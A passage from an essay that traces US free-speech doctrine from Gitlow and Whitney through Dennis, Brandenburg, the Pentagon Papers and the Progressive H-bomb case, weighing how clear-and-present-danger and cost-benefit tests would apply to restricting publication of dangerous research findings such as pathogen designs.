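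The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925). Justice Edward Sanford's opinion removed the question of danger almost entirely by limiting the *Schenck* test to statutes that banned conduct. Because New York had banned a class of speech, he reasoned, courts should accept the legislature's judgment of the danger unless it was unreasonable. He wrote that the state did not have to wait for a revolutionary spark to become a fire. vLex's *Bad Tendency Test* describes this as virtually a return to the older standard.

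Holmes and Brandeis dissented. Holmes replied to the argument that the manifesto was an incitement by saying that "every idea is an incitement", because anyone who believes an idea may act on it. He saw no present danger that the manifesto would persuade many people. Governor Al Smith pardoned Gitlow at the end of 1925.

Under Sanford's approach, a researcher charged with breaking a ban on publishing pathogen designs could not defend himself by showing that his own paper was harmless. *Gitlow* is even less useful to legislators deciding which findings are dangerous enough to restrict, because it establishes only that courts will trust their judgment.

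### Whitney and time to answer

Anita Whitney's offence involved even less speech. In November 1919 she attended a convention in Oakland that organised the California branch of the Communist Labor Party. She supported a resolution committing the party to seek power through elections. The delegates rejected it in favour of a more radical programme, but she stayed until the end and remained a member. A jury convicted her under the state's criminal syndicalism law, and she faced one to fourteen years in prison. She said she had never wanted the party to become an instrument of violence. The prosecution relied on her continued membership to show that she knew what the party stood for.

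The Court upheld Whitney's conviction in *Whitney v. California* (1927), and Sanford's majority opinion again deferred to the legislature. Brandeis voted with the majority for technical reasons: Whitney had not argued at her trial that there was no clear and present danger, and there was some testimony about a criminal conspiracy by IWW members. But his separate opinion, which Holmes joined, was in effect a dissent from the Court's reasoning.

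Brandeis began by observing that the Court had never explained how to tell when a danger is clear, or how remote it can be and still count as present. He argued that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the proper remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". In his view, the government may therefore suppress speech only when the harm is so imminent that it may occur before there has been an opportunity for full discussion.

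Brandeis added that the harm must be serious. A state could punish trespassing, for example, but it could not punish someone for advocating a moral right to cross unfenced land, even if some listeners were about to do so. He also rejected the deference to legislatures in *Gitlow*. In his view, a legislature's declaration that a kind of speech was dangerous created only a presumption, and a defendant could try to prove that the danger had not existed in his own case.

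The governor of California pardoned Whitney within weeks of the decision, so she did not spend long in prison. Brandeis's opinion remained influential long afterward, and it is the best version of the test to come out of this period. It gives courts a definite question that a laboratory could also ask: is there time to prevent the harm by a less drastic method than silence?

Brandeis, however, was thinking of arguments, such as those in a communist programme, whose fallacies discussion can expose. Discussion cannot stop an accurate pathogen design from working. Time may still help in other ways. If a paper describes a flaw in widely used software, the manufacturer may be able to protect the public by fixing it before anyone exploits it.

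## 1951 to 1969: Weighing probability against gravity, then requiring imminence

A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a position close to Brandeis's in *Bridges v. California* (1941), two months after he died. The case concerned fines that a Los Angeles court had imposed for contempt on people who commented in print on unfinished cases. Harry Bridges, a labour leader, had published a telegram to the secretary of labor in which he criticised a judge's ruling and indicated that enforcing it would lead to a strike. The publisher of the *Los Angeles Times* had run editorials about other cases. The California courts held that a "reasonable tendency" to interfere with justice was enough to punish such comments. This was the bad-tendency standard, applied to speech that might influence judges rather than soldiers.

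Justice Hugo Black, writing for five of the nine justices, threw out the fines. He drew from the earlier cases a working principle that a state can punish words only when the harm is "extremely serious and the degree of imminence extremely high." On this reading, the government has to meet both requirements in full, so it can't punish a speaker for a minor nuisance that is certain to happen this afternoon or for a catastrophe that might happen in ten years.

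Black wrote that it would have weighed heavily if California's legislature had considered comment on pending cases and judged it a danger. The legislature had never done so, and had passed a law protecting most such comment. A statute aimed at a specific class of AI findings would therefore start from a stronger position than a prosecution under a vague general offence.

### The Communist Party leaders

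In July 1948 a federal grand jury indicted the leaders of the Communist Party of the United States, including its general secretary, Eugene Dennis, under the Smith Act of 1940. The Act made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, to organise a group that advocated it, or to conspire to do either. Prosecutors charged the eleven men who stood trial with conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate violent overthrow, and to advocate it themselves, but did not accuse them of attempting a revolution.

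The trial lasted nine months and produced a record of 16,000 pages. The judge told the jurors that they could convict only if the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit". He decided the question of danger himself, ruling that if the jury found everything else proved, the danger was sufficient as a matter of law. The jury convicted all eleven. All but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

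The appeal went to Learned Hand, who had protected *The Masses* in 1917. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, Hand was bound by the Supreme Court's test, and the government had offered no evidence of a present danger of communist revolution, but he believed that judges had limited authority to enforce the First Amendment. MTSU's *Dennis v. United States*, an entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, says Hand saw the problem as how long a government must wait once it has discovered such a conspiracy. He restated the test to have courts decide in each case whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified as much interference with speech as was necessary to avoid the danger.

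In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by a 6–2 vote. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for himself and three other justices, adopted Hand's wording, the discounted-danger formula, as the rule.

Vinson acknowledged that later decisions had leaned towards the view of Holmes and Brandeis and away from *Gitlow*, and he accepted that a court must look for a clear and present danger even when a legislature has banned a class of speech outright. But he made such a danger much easier to find. The government did not have to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". In his view, the danger lay in the conspiracy, a disciplined group ready to strike whenever its leaders thought the time was right, during a period of uprisings abroad and very bad relations with the Soviet Union. The danger was present because the conspiracy already existed, even though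 the revolution might be many years away or never come.

The 1919 wording allows this reading. Greenawalt, in *"Clear and Present Danger" and Criminal Speech*, notes that one can call global warming a present danger even if the harm will not occur for decades. Distant harm can also be nearly certain, he adds, as with the illnesses that some teenage smokers will get in middle age. But he finds it more natural to read "present" as requiring the harm to follow the speech closely, since "clear" already covers probability and "present" would otherwise add nothing.

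Vinson's reasoning has a worse problem. He rejected the probability of success as the criterion, because even a doomed uprising would do serious damage, but on the next page he adopted a formula in which improbability counts in the speaker's favour. The two passages are consistent if the harm being weighed is an attempted revolution rather than a successful one. But then the gravity should be that of a failed revolt, and Vinson had described the ultimate value at stake as society's power to protect its very structure. He seems to have combined the gravity of a successful revolution with the probability of an attempted one. An official could make the same mistake with a pathogen paper by multiplying the death toll of a pandemic by the chance that somebody tries to start one.

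Two justices who voted with Vinson did not join his opinion. Felix Frankfurter thought the weighing was mainly a job for Congress. Robert Jackson wanted to keep the original test for cases like a hot-headed speech on a street corner, where a judge can see the whole situation. To apply it to an international conspiracy, he wrote, judges would have to forecast events that baffled the best-informed foreign offices, and their answers would reflect little more than their own politics. Jackson concluded from this that the government should win, but his point about forecasting is sound whichever side it favours.

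Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, places Vinson's version of the test between the 1919 test and the bad-tendency test. That seems right for most cases. For the gravest harms, Vinson's version may be no stricter than bad tendency, because a grave enough harm can justify restricting speech even when the harm is unlikely.

### The formula as an inequality

Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, writes Hand's rule in symbols. A court should uphold a restriction when

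B < P × L

where B is the cost of the restriction, P is the probability that the speech will cause harm, and L is the size of the harm if it happens. Hand had used the same inequality in a 1947 negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, to decide how much care its owner should have taken. Barges come loose often enough for an insurer to estimate the risk. Nobody had comparable records of communist revolutions in the United States.

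Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading advocate of applying economics to law, expanded the formula in a 1986 article. Hammer gives his version as

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ

Posner split the cost of the restriction into two parts. V is the value of the information that the public loses, which depends on how much the speech is worth and how much of it the restriction suppresses. E is the cost of legal error, since judges will misjudge some cases and some judges may favour the political views they already hold. On the other side of the inequality, n is the number of years until the harm and i is an annual discount rate, so a harm counts for less the further away it is, and an immediate harm (n = 0) is not discounted. Ibrahim (1997), in *Giving the Internet An Acid Bath of Economics*, states the inequality in the same form and finds that it protects political speech well, because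 the loss from suppressing such speech is high and extremists usually have to win power before they can do much harm. The second reason does not apply to a working pathogen design, which could do harm without anyone first winning power.

Posner later changed the terms. In *The Speech Market and the Legacy of Schenck* (2002), Posner would ban speech only when

pH / (1 + d)ⁿ + O ≥ B + A

In this version, p is the probability of harm, H is its size and d is the discount rate. B is now the benefits of the speech, and A, the cost of administering a ban, replaces legal error, though elsewhere in the essay he still counts errors among the costs of regulation. O is the offence the speech gives. It is not discounted because people are offended immediately, and he goes on to argue against giving it much weight. He describes the formulas as a way of thinking about regulation, not an algorithm for judges,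 because so little is known about the social effects of free speech.

Posner argues that the government objected to Schenck's leaflet because it endangered an important national project, not because it was false, and he compares the leaflet to spreading "a truthful formula for making poison gas". This remark matters more for research than any of the symbols in his essay. The comparison is unfair to Schenck, whose leaflet was an argument that draftees could reject, but it fits an accurate pathogen design. Hand's formula can take account of such a design, whereas Holmes's defence of free trade in ideas could not.

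Posner's inequality also omits a limit in Hand's sentence, which allowed only as much interference as was *necessary* to avoid the danger. Hammer observes that the formula does not require a court to choose the narrowest restriction that works. If a total ban and a much milder measure would each do less harm than the speech is expected to cause, both pass. Suppose a laboratory could avoid nearly all the risk from a software flaw by waiting ninety days for a repair before publishing. The inequality might still allow permanent secrecy, although Hand's wording would not.

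### Two findings

In one hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in hospital equipment, and publishing it has a 50% chance of leading to 1,000 deaths almost at once. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1,000, or 500 deaths. In another, a researcher develops a method for designing pathogens, and publishing it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people ten years later. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, or about 744 if officials discount future deaths at 3% a year.

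The formula ranks the pathogen method as the more dangerous publication, although it will almost certainly hurt nobody. Under Black's rule in *Bridges*, by contrast, a court could plausibly find the harm from publishing the hospital flaw serious and imminent enough to justify a restriction, but the pathogen method would fail on imminence no matter how many people might die.

To decide, officials also need a figure for the harm a restriction would do. Suppose they put the lost benefits of publication and the harm from legal error together at the equivalent of 400 lives for each finding. They would restrict the hospital flaw, since 500 is more than 400. Their decision on the pathogen method depends on the probability they assign to the pandemic.

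| Chance that publication causes the pandemic | Expected deaths | Discounted at 3% over ten years | Decision if a restriction costs 400 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 7 | Publish |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 74 | Publish |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 744 | Restrict |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,441 | Restrict |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 74,409 | Restrict |

The decision changes at a probability of about 1 in 186,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, because no one has a record of hundreds of thousands of similar publications from which to count the resulting pandemics. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. An official could therefore choose 1 in 10,000 to justify suppressing the method, or 1 in a million to justify releasing it, without saying anything demonstrably false.

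Delay changes the result surprisingly little. Ten years of discounting at 3% removes only about a quarter of the expected loss, while the probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. Brandeis had required the government to show that the harm was imminent, whereas Posner's formula only discounts later harms modestly. Even that discount is disputable, because many people would refuse to count a death in ten years as less bad than a death today. Hammer notes that at a discount rate of zero, the formula treats every harm as though it were imminent.

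### Whether to put a floor under the probability

Critics of *Dennis* object that its formula permits almost any restriction on speech if the feared harm is large enough. They are right about the arithmetic, because any probability above zero, multiplied by enough deaths, will outweigh a fixed loss of speech. Someone who fears human extinction can easily reach that number of deaths.

A defender of the formula can reply that large numbers belong on both sides. The pathogen method might also help someone develop a vaccine, and if publishing it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a pandemic of the same size, the expected deaths cancel out. This reply is good in principle, but in practice officials are likely to picture the attack vividly and the vaccine only vaguely. Posner similarly observes that everyone can see a riot, while the benefits of a speech are diffuse and nearly impossible to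 prove in court. He suggests that judges should assume the benefits of speech are great and demand proof of great harm. That would raise the 400 in the example, perhaps a lot, but a large enough catastrophe would still outweigh it, and Posner himself makes an exception for "calamitous dangers."

Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, defends another solution, which he finds in the Supreme Court's own decisions. A threat has to reach a minimum probability before a court weighs it, however large the harm would be. He gives two reasons. The government usually knows much more about an alleged threat than the court does, which gives the would-be censor an advantage. And judges, like other people without special training in risk, tend to overestimate dangers that are very unlikely but emotionally powerful. Sunstein (2002) had similarly described how people who lack statistics fall back on rules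 of thumb. If Masur is right, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a terrifying event is probably too high, and the formula would carry that error into its result.

A floor has its own drawbacks. If it were 1 in 1,000, a court would have to ignore the pathogen method at a probability just below that, even though the expected loss would be nearly 100,000 lives. Small risks also add up. A thousand papers that each carried an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the pandemic would together carry a chance of about 1%. A judge considers one defendant and one paper, and it would be unjust to punish that author for the risk from the other 999. A legislature or laboratory makes policy for all thousand papers, so it can reasonably consider their combined risk. Masur's floor is therefore more attractive as a rule for courts than as a publication policy.

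In *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) asks why officials who regulate speech shouldn't have to show that the benefits of a rule justify its costs, as American regulators routinely do. He considers three answers. The first, that costs and benefits are hard to measure, does not satisfy him because people can still weigh them informally. He takes more seriously the second, that officials may be biased when they judge speech, but thinks institutional safeguards could reduce that risk. He prefers the third, that the speech protected by strict rules did not turn out to be especially harmful. He thinks this was probably true in the United States from 1960 to 2001 but is less sure about the years since, mainly because of terrorist recruitment. In a 2015 column quoted in *Sunstein & Posner Moving Censorship from "Off the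 Wall" to "On the Wall"* (Blackman, 2015), he had already suggested that the harm from extreme speech might far exceed its value if it created a real risk of large numbers of deaths.

Sunstein's preferred defence of strict protection does not carry over to technical findings, because the reassuring record he relies on is of political speech. That radicals failed to start a revolution in forty years is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published a reliable method for making a pathogen more transmissible. His worry about bias is still relevant, since an AI company may, for example, exaggerate the danger of its rivals' open releases, and a government may prefer to keep a useful discovery to itself.

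Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, observes that most free speech problems are problems of causation, about whether speech led or would lead to some consequence. The formula does not solve that problem, and it would be an unsafe basis for sending anyone to prison. It does make people state their assumptions, and a laboratory could use it sensibly by writing down its estimates, varying them as in the table, and noticing when the decision depends on a guess.

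### Yates and advocacy of action

The Supreme Court began to retreat from *Dennis* in *Yates v. United States* (1957), without overruling it. Fourteen Communist Party officials in California had been through much the same trial as Dennis, except that the judge didn't require the jury to find that the defendants taught "action", in language likely to incite people to it. Dennis's jury had to find this, but the California judge thought the Supreme Court's decision in *Dennis* had made it unnecessary.

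Justice John Marshall Harlan II disagreed, writing that the Smith Act did not reach people who taught violent revolution as an abstract doctrine, even if they hoped it would come. The government had to show that the speaker urged listeners to do something, not just to believe something. The Court ordered the acquittal of five defendants and allowed new trials for the other nine, but the government dropped the cases because it lacked such evidence.

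Under Harlan's reading, speakers could be punished for urging listeners to act "now or in the future", so the action did not have to be imminent. He was also interpreting a statute, as Hand had been in 1917, so Congress could in theory have responded with a broader one. His reading made prosecutors look closely at the words again, and most of them found little in party textbooks they could use.

### Brandenburg and Hess

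Clarence Brandenburg led a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio. In 1964 he invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm, where hooded men, some armed, burned a cross. Brandenburg said on film that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress the white race, there might have to be some "revengeance" taken. Only the Klansmen and the television crew were there. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 criminal syndicalism law much like the one California had used against Anita Whitney. It fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

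The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) and overruled *Whitney*. The short opinion is unsigned, but *Brandenburg v. Ohio and Its Relationship to Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* (Field, 2018) identifies Justice Abe Fortas as its author. Field clerked for Fortas that year and worked on the case with him. Fortas had resigned over a financial scandal by the time the Court announced the opinion.

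Under the imminence test that the Court adopted, a government that wants to punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking must prove that the speaker directed the words to inciting or producing lawless action, that the action was imminent, and that the words were likely to produce it. Most lawyers read the first requirement as one of intent. Some also read it as a requirement about the words themselves, which would make it a partial return to Hand's rule in the *Masses* case. The third requirement works as a probability floor of the kind Masur describes, and the floor is high.

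The test does not consider the gravity of the harm, so a speaker who urges an assassination next year is better protected than one who urges a crowd to break a shop window now. Posner considers this a mistake because it rules out weighing how soon a harm may come against how bad it would be. He thinks a government should be able to act against a sufficiently grave harm even if it is unlikely. The justices neither explained nor acknowledged their departure from *Dennis*, which they cited as though it had always stood for the new rule. The decision nevertheless ended the use of Hand's formula against political advocacy.

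The Court struck down the Ohio law for punishing mere advocacy, so it did not need to apply its test to what Brandenburg said. It applied the test in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Sheriff's deputies had cleared a crowd from a street during an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University. Gregory Hess, standing at the kerb, said loudly and with an obscenity that the demonstrators would take the street "later" or "again"; witnesses disagreed about which word he used. A state court convicted him of disorderly conduct, finding that he meant to incite further lawlessness and was likely to do so.

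The Supreme Court reversed Hess's conviction. It reasoned that he was at best counselling moderation for the moment and at worst advocating illegal action at some indefinite time in the future. He also had not addressed any particular person or group. The state court had relied on a "tendency to lead to violence", which the justices held was not enough. They found no imminence in "later" even though the crowd was already angry and the street was a few feet away, so a court is unlikely to find it in a plan that will take months.

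### Instructions and scientific results

A paper that contains a working pathogen design meets none of these requirements. Its authors have urged nobody to commit a crime, so their words are not directed to producing one. A reader who wanted to misuse the design would need weeks or months of laboratory work, and the chance that any given reader will try is tiny. If the imminence test governs, the government can't punish the authors, however many people might die.

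A lawyer for the scientists would say this result is right, because if the Constitution protects a Klansman who talks of revenge, it must also protect people who mean no harm. The government's lawyer would answer that the Court in *Brandenburg* set a rule for advocacy, and that the reasons for it do not extend to a recipe. Both arguments are reasonable, but the government better explains why imminence mattered. Posner, like Brandeis, thought it mattered because an imminent danger leaves other speakers no time to reply, and a reply cannot stop a working recipe from being used, however much time there is.

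Greenawalt gives a court another way to side with the government. He argues that free speech principles cover only some kinds of communication, and that states punish much speech connected with crime, such as an agreement between two people to run an illegal lottery, without anyone treating it as a constitutional matter. He would punish public advocacy only if it seriously and expressly calls for a specific crime in the very near future and is reasonably likely to contribute to that crime, which is about as strict as the Supreme Court's test. But he thinks the protection should depend on the kind of speech, so a court could apply a strict rule to speeches at rallies without applying it to technical instructions.

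The imminence test is close to useless for a laboratory choosing a publication policy, because nearly everything the laboratory might want to publish would pass it, including the results its staff feared most.

Justice William Douglas, one of the Court's strongest defenders of free speech, had recognized the distinction in 1951. He dissented in *Dennis* because the defendants had only taught from Marxist books that anyone could find in a library. He wrote that he would have had no doubts about punishing them if they had been teaching techniques of sabotage, the planting of bombs or the art of street warfare. But he was thinking of revolutionaries training recruits, and he did not discuss a scientist who publishes equally dangerous facts for other scientists.

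## 1971 to 1979: Court orders against publishing military and nuclear secrets

In the advocacy cases, the defendants had already spoken, and judges had to decide whether to punish them. A government that wants to stop a publication in advance must meet a heavier burden of justification. The Supreme Court had hardly discussed what danger might be great enough to justify such a restraint until 1931, when it borrowed from *Schenck* to do so.

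In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that let a judge close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's weekly had accused local officials of tolerating crime over nine issues. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent such orders, but he allowed for exceptional cases. He quoted Holmes's remark that a nation at war will not tolerate some things people may say in peacetime. He added that nobody would doubt a government's power to prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops."

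Hughes made this point in passing, since Near involved no military secrets, and he relied on a case about punishment. But troopships are a much better example than Schenck's leaflet. Nobody can refute a true sailing date, and a submarine captain who reads it needs no persuading to attack and already has the means. The danger also ends when the ship arrives, so the government needs to keep the date secret for only a few days. Among AI findings, an unpatched software flaw comes closest, because the secret becomes worthless once the flaw is repaired. The danger from a pathogen design or a set of model weights has no similar end point.

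### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing parts of a classified government history of decisions about Vietnam, which became known as the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. Four days after hearing the case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The unsigned opinion is three paragraphs long and holds only that the government had not met its burden. Each of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to explain why.

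Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed almost no court orders against publication. Justice William Brennan objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. He would have required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event like endangering a transport ship already at sea. He left open whether the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, even in peacetime.

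Potter Stewart's opinion, which Byron White joined, supplied the standard that later judges and scholars use most. Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people." Brennan, Black and Douglas demanded at least as much, so five justices would have refused an order against publication on any weaker showing, at least where Congress had not authorised such orders.

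Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had refused to give the president the power to block publication, most notably when it rejected Wilson's clause in 1917. White voted for the newspapers although he was confident that the disclosures would do substantial damage. He warned them that they might still be prosecuted, and wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts too weak to support an injunction. The decision therefore offers little protection to someone whom the government prosecutes after publication.

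### Stewart's words and Holmes's

Stewart required that *damage* would *surely* follow, whereas Holmes had required only a *danger*, meaning a clear chance of harm. Stewart's word "immediate" is also harder to apply to distant harm than Holmes's "present", which Chief Justice Vinson had used in *Dennis* for a revolution that might be many years away.

"Direct" limits the chain of causes, roughly as Holmes's "proximity" did. Harm can be direct even if someone else must act, since the submarine captain still has to fire, but the word does seem to exclude harm that depends on a long series of later decisions. "Irreparable" has no counterpart in the 1919 test. It comes from the law of injunctions, where judges usually decline to forbid an act if money could compensate for the harm afterwards. The harm must also fall on the nation or its people, which suggests something larger than the "substantive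 evils" of 1919, since those had included a few men failing to report for the draft.

Neither formula mentions intent. In *Schenck*, the intent requirement came from the Espionage Act. An injunction is not a finding of guilt, so Stewart did not need to ask what the editors were trying to achieve. A researcher's good motives might help in a criminal trial but would be nearly irrelevant if the government asked a judge to block the paper's publication.

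Stewart's standard requires that disclosure will "surely" cause harm, so a government could not use it to block publication of a pathogen method with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a pandemic. The standard is therefore no better than the imminence test as a publication policy for a laboratory.

### A murder trial in Nebraska

Five years later, the Court brought Learned Hand's discounted-danger formula into the law of prior restraint in a case that did not involve national security. In October 1975, police found six members of a family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people, and charged Erwin Simants. The trial judge found "a clear and present danger that pre-trial publicity could impinge" on Simants's right to a fair trial. He forbade the press to report a confession and other evidence until the court had chosen a jury.

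Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), quoted Hand's sentence and then overturned the order. He accepted that an unfair trial would be a grave harm. But the trial judge had found only that publicity *could* cause one, and had not found that milder measures, such as postponing the trial or questioning jurors more carefully, would fail. The order was also unlikely to work, because in so small a town rumours would spread by word of mouth and might do more damage than accurate news reports. The Court concluded that nobody had shown the probability of harm with the degree of certainty that prior restraint requires.

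Burger applied the formula that had been used to imprison the Communist leaders, but he read it differently and ruled for the newspapers. He gave weight to Hand's word "necessary", and he required a degree of certainty even though the harm was grave. Justice Lewis Powell added that a judge should not issue an order if earlier publicity, or publicity from people the order does not bind, would make it ineffective.

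A laboratory could ask almost the same questions before withholding a result. It would ask whether delaying the result or releasing only part of it would be enough, and whether another group is about to publish the same thing.

### How Morland found the secret

The closest US precedent for banning technical research concerns a magazine article. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland had served in the air force and had taken only a few science courses at college. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons, and thought that explaining how a hydrogen bomb worked would make it seem less mysterious. He also hoped to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

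Morland (2005) recalls asking a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb and getting a hint from a student. He compared the drawings in two encyclopedias, interviewed weapons scientists, and used a $500 travel allowance to take public tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He learned a lot about the factories on the tours, but not what they made. In Los Alamos he showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a veteran of the wartime bomb project, whose offhand comment helped him connect what he had learned. Morland's sources were open, but they included people who knew more than was in the encyclopedias.

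Sam Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to outside reviewers, including four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory who later helped the defence. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) report in *Born Secret* that a graduate student gave another copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens had for years challenged his students to work out the secret. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when it refused, he passed the draft to the Department of Energy.

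The editors then sent the article to the department themselves and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors declined, and the government sued on March 8, 1979.

### The statute and the affidavits

Unlike in 1971, the government had a statute that authorised an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the attorney general ask a court to prevent the disclosure of restricted data, which the Act defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some information on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if its author has never worked for the government. The Act also punishes anyone who discloses it with "reason to believe" that it will be used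 to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, said in a sworn statement for the government that much of the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. He did not believe that scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew these concepts. The secretary of state swore that publication would irreparably impair national security by spreading such weapons, and the secretary of defense predicted that it would substantially increase the risk of their spread.

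The defence answered that any diligent person could find the information and that other nations already had it or could get it. One of its experts, Theodore Postol, used an article by Bethe as a source. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, swore that publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on an ineffective system of secrecy.

The Argonne reviewers' reactions to the draft were more mixed than either set of affidavits. They found serious technical errors and none of the numbers needed to build a bomb, and thought that a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. Some of the ideas were new to them, though they expected any competent physicist who worked on the problem to reach the same ones. One of the four, George Stanford, worried that the article might remove some of the bomb's mystique and so prompt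 a country to begin research it otherwise would not have. Day replied that mystique did not deter governments that wanted a bomb and had the money to build one, and served mainly to keep the public ignorant.

Robert Warren, the federal trial judge in Milwaukee who heard the case, considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him. He decided that a panel would only add to the expert opinions he already had.

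### Judge Warren's reasoning

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, because a country would also need a large industrial base and a group of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and develop the bomb faster. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s left an elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion. Warren thought delay could matter greatly even if other countries were bound to get the bomb eventually.

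Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but later judges could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Because of this "disparity of risk," he decided that he had to avoid the irreversible mistake. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

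He reconciled his decision with the earlier cases by likening the article to a report of troop movements, reasoning that a nuclear war could now begin without warning. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers as old history whose disclosure threatened little more than embarrassment. That describes the 1971 case poorly, since Stewart and White both thought some of the documents would do real harm. His reliance on the statute was better supported, because both justices had left room for Congress to authorise such an order.

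Warren offered to appoint five mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. The federation had warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise questions the public needed to discuss. No mediation took place, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction.

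### How the order collapsed

Morland and his editors refused to seek security clearances, so they could not read parts of the evidence against them. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on the 1956 hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The defence asked Warren to lift the order, but he left it in place after the government argued that a reader would need Morland's article to make sense of the report. The government classified Warren's opinion and denied the defendants permission to read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

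Physicists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained his own theory of how the bomb worked in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. One newspaper published it and several others threatened to. The government dropped its case in September. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) with the single word "dismissed".

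*The Progressive* published the article in November after a delay of about six months, which DeVolpi and colleagues described in 1981 as the longest prior restraint in US history. A month later, the magazine printed a page of corrections from Morland. He had learned, partly from the censored court papers, that several ideas the government had fought to suppress were wrong.

The lawsuit also showed the public that the article was worth reading. DeVolpi and colleagues had been unable to judge how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real weapon, but Bethe's affidavit publicly settled much of that doubt. The episode seems to have made officials more cautious. In 2015 the Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his memoir about the hydrogen bomb but did not try to block its publication. The resulting press coverage made the book something of a bestseller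 anyway, as the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* recounts.

### Was the danger ever present?

The case is a weak precedent. Warren only had to find that the government was reasonably likely to win at trial, and no trial took place. No higher court reviewed his reasoning, and no other judge has to follow it.

Warren found that the article *could* help a medium-sized nation move faster and *could* materially reduce the time that some countries needed. A few findings later he concluded that publication *will* cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but he gave no evidence to justify the change from "could" to "will". Brennan had rejected this kind of claim in 1971, as had Burger in 1976.

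Warren made the damage immediate by defining it as the *acceleration* of other countries' progress toward a bomb. On that definition, harm occurs when a foreign engineer reads the magazine, even if no bomb is ever built. Vinson had reasoned similarly in *Dennis*, where he located the danger in the conspiracy rather than the revolution. If courts defined the harm from AI research the same way, the proximity requirement would not exclude any publication that gives uplift, because the damage would occur on the day it appeared.

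The danger was not present in the ordinary sense, because a government would first have had to decide that it wanted a hydrogen bomb, pay for the programme and spend years on it. After 1979, the next new country to announce a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998. That is weak evidence about the article, since few governments may have wanted such a weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with immediate damage.

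Warren's argument about irreversible mistakes deserves more respect. A magazine cannot take back a secret once it has published it, so it has a good reason to wait when a delay would do little harm. But Warren compared the worst possible result of wrongly allowing publication with the ordinary result of wrongly forbidding it, and he never estimated how likely the worst result was. Used that way, the argument would justify withholding almost anything about weapons forever. A laboratory could use it more modestly, to hold back a result for a fixed period while it checks the danger.

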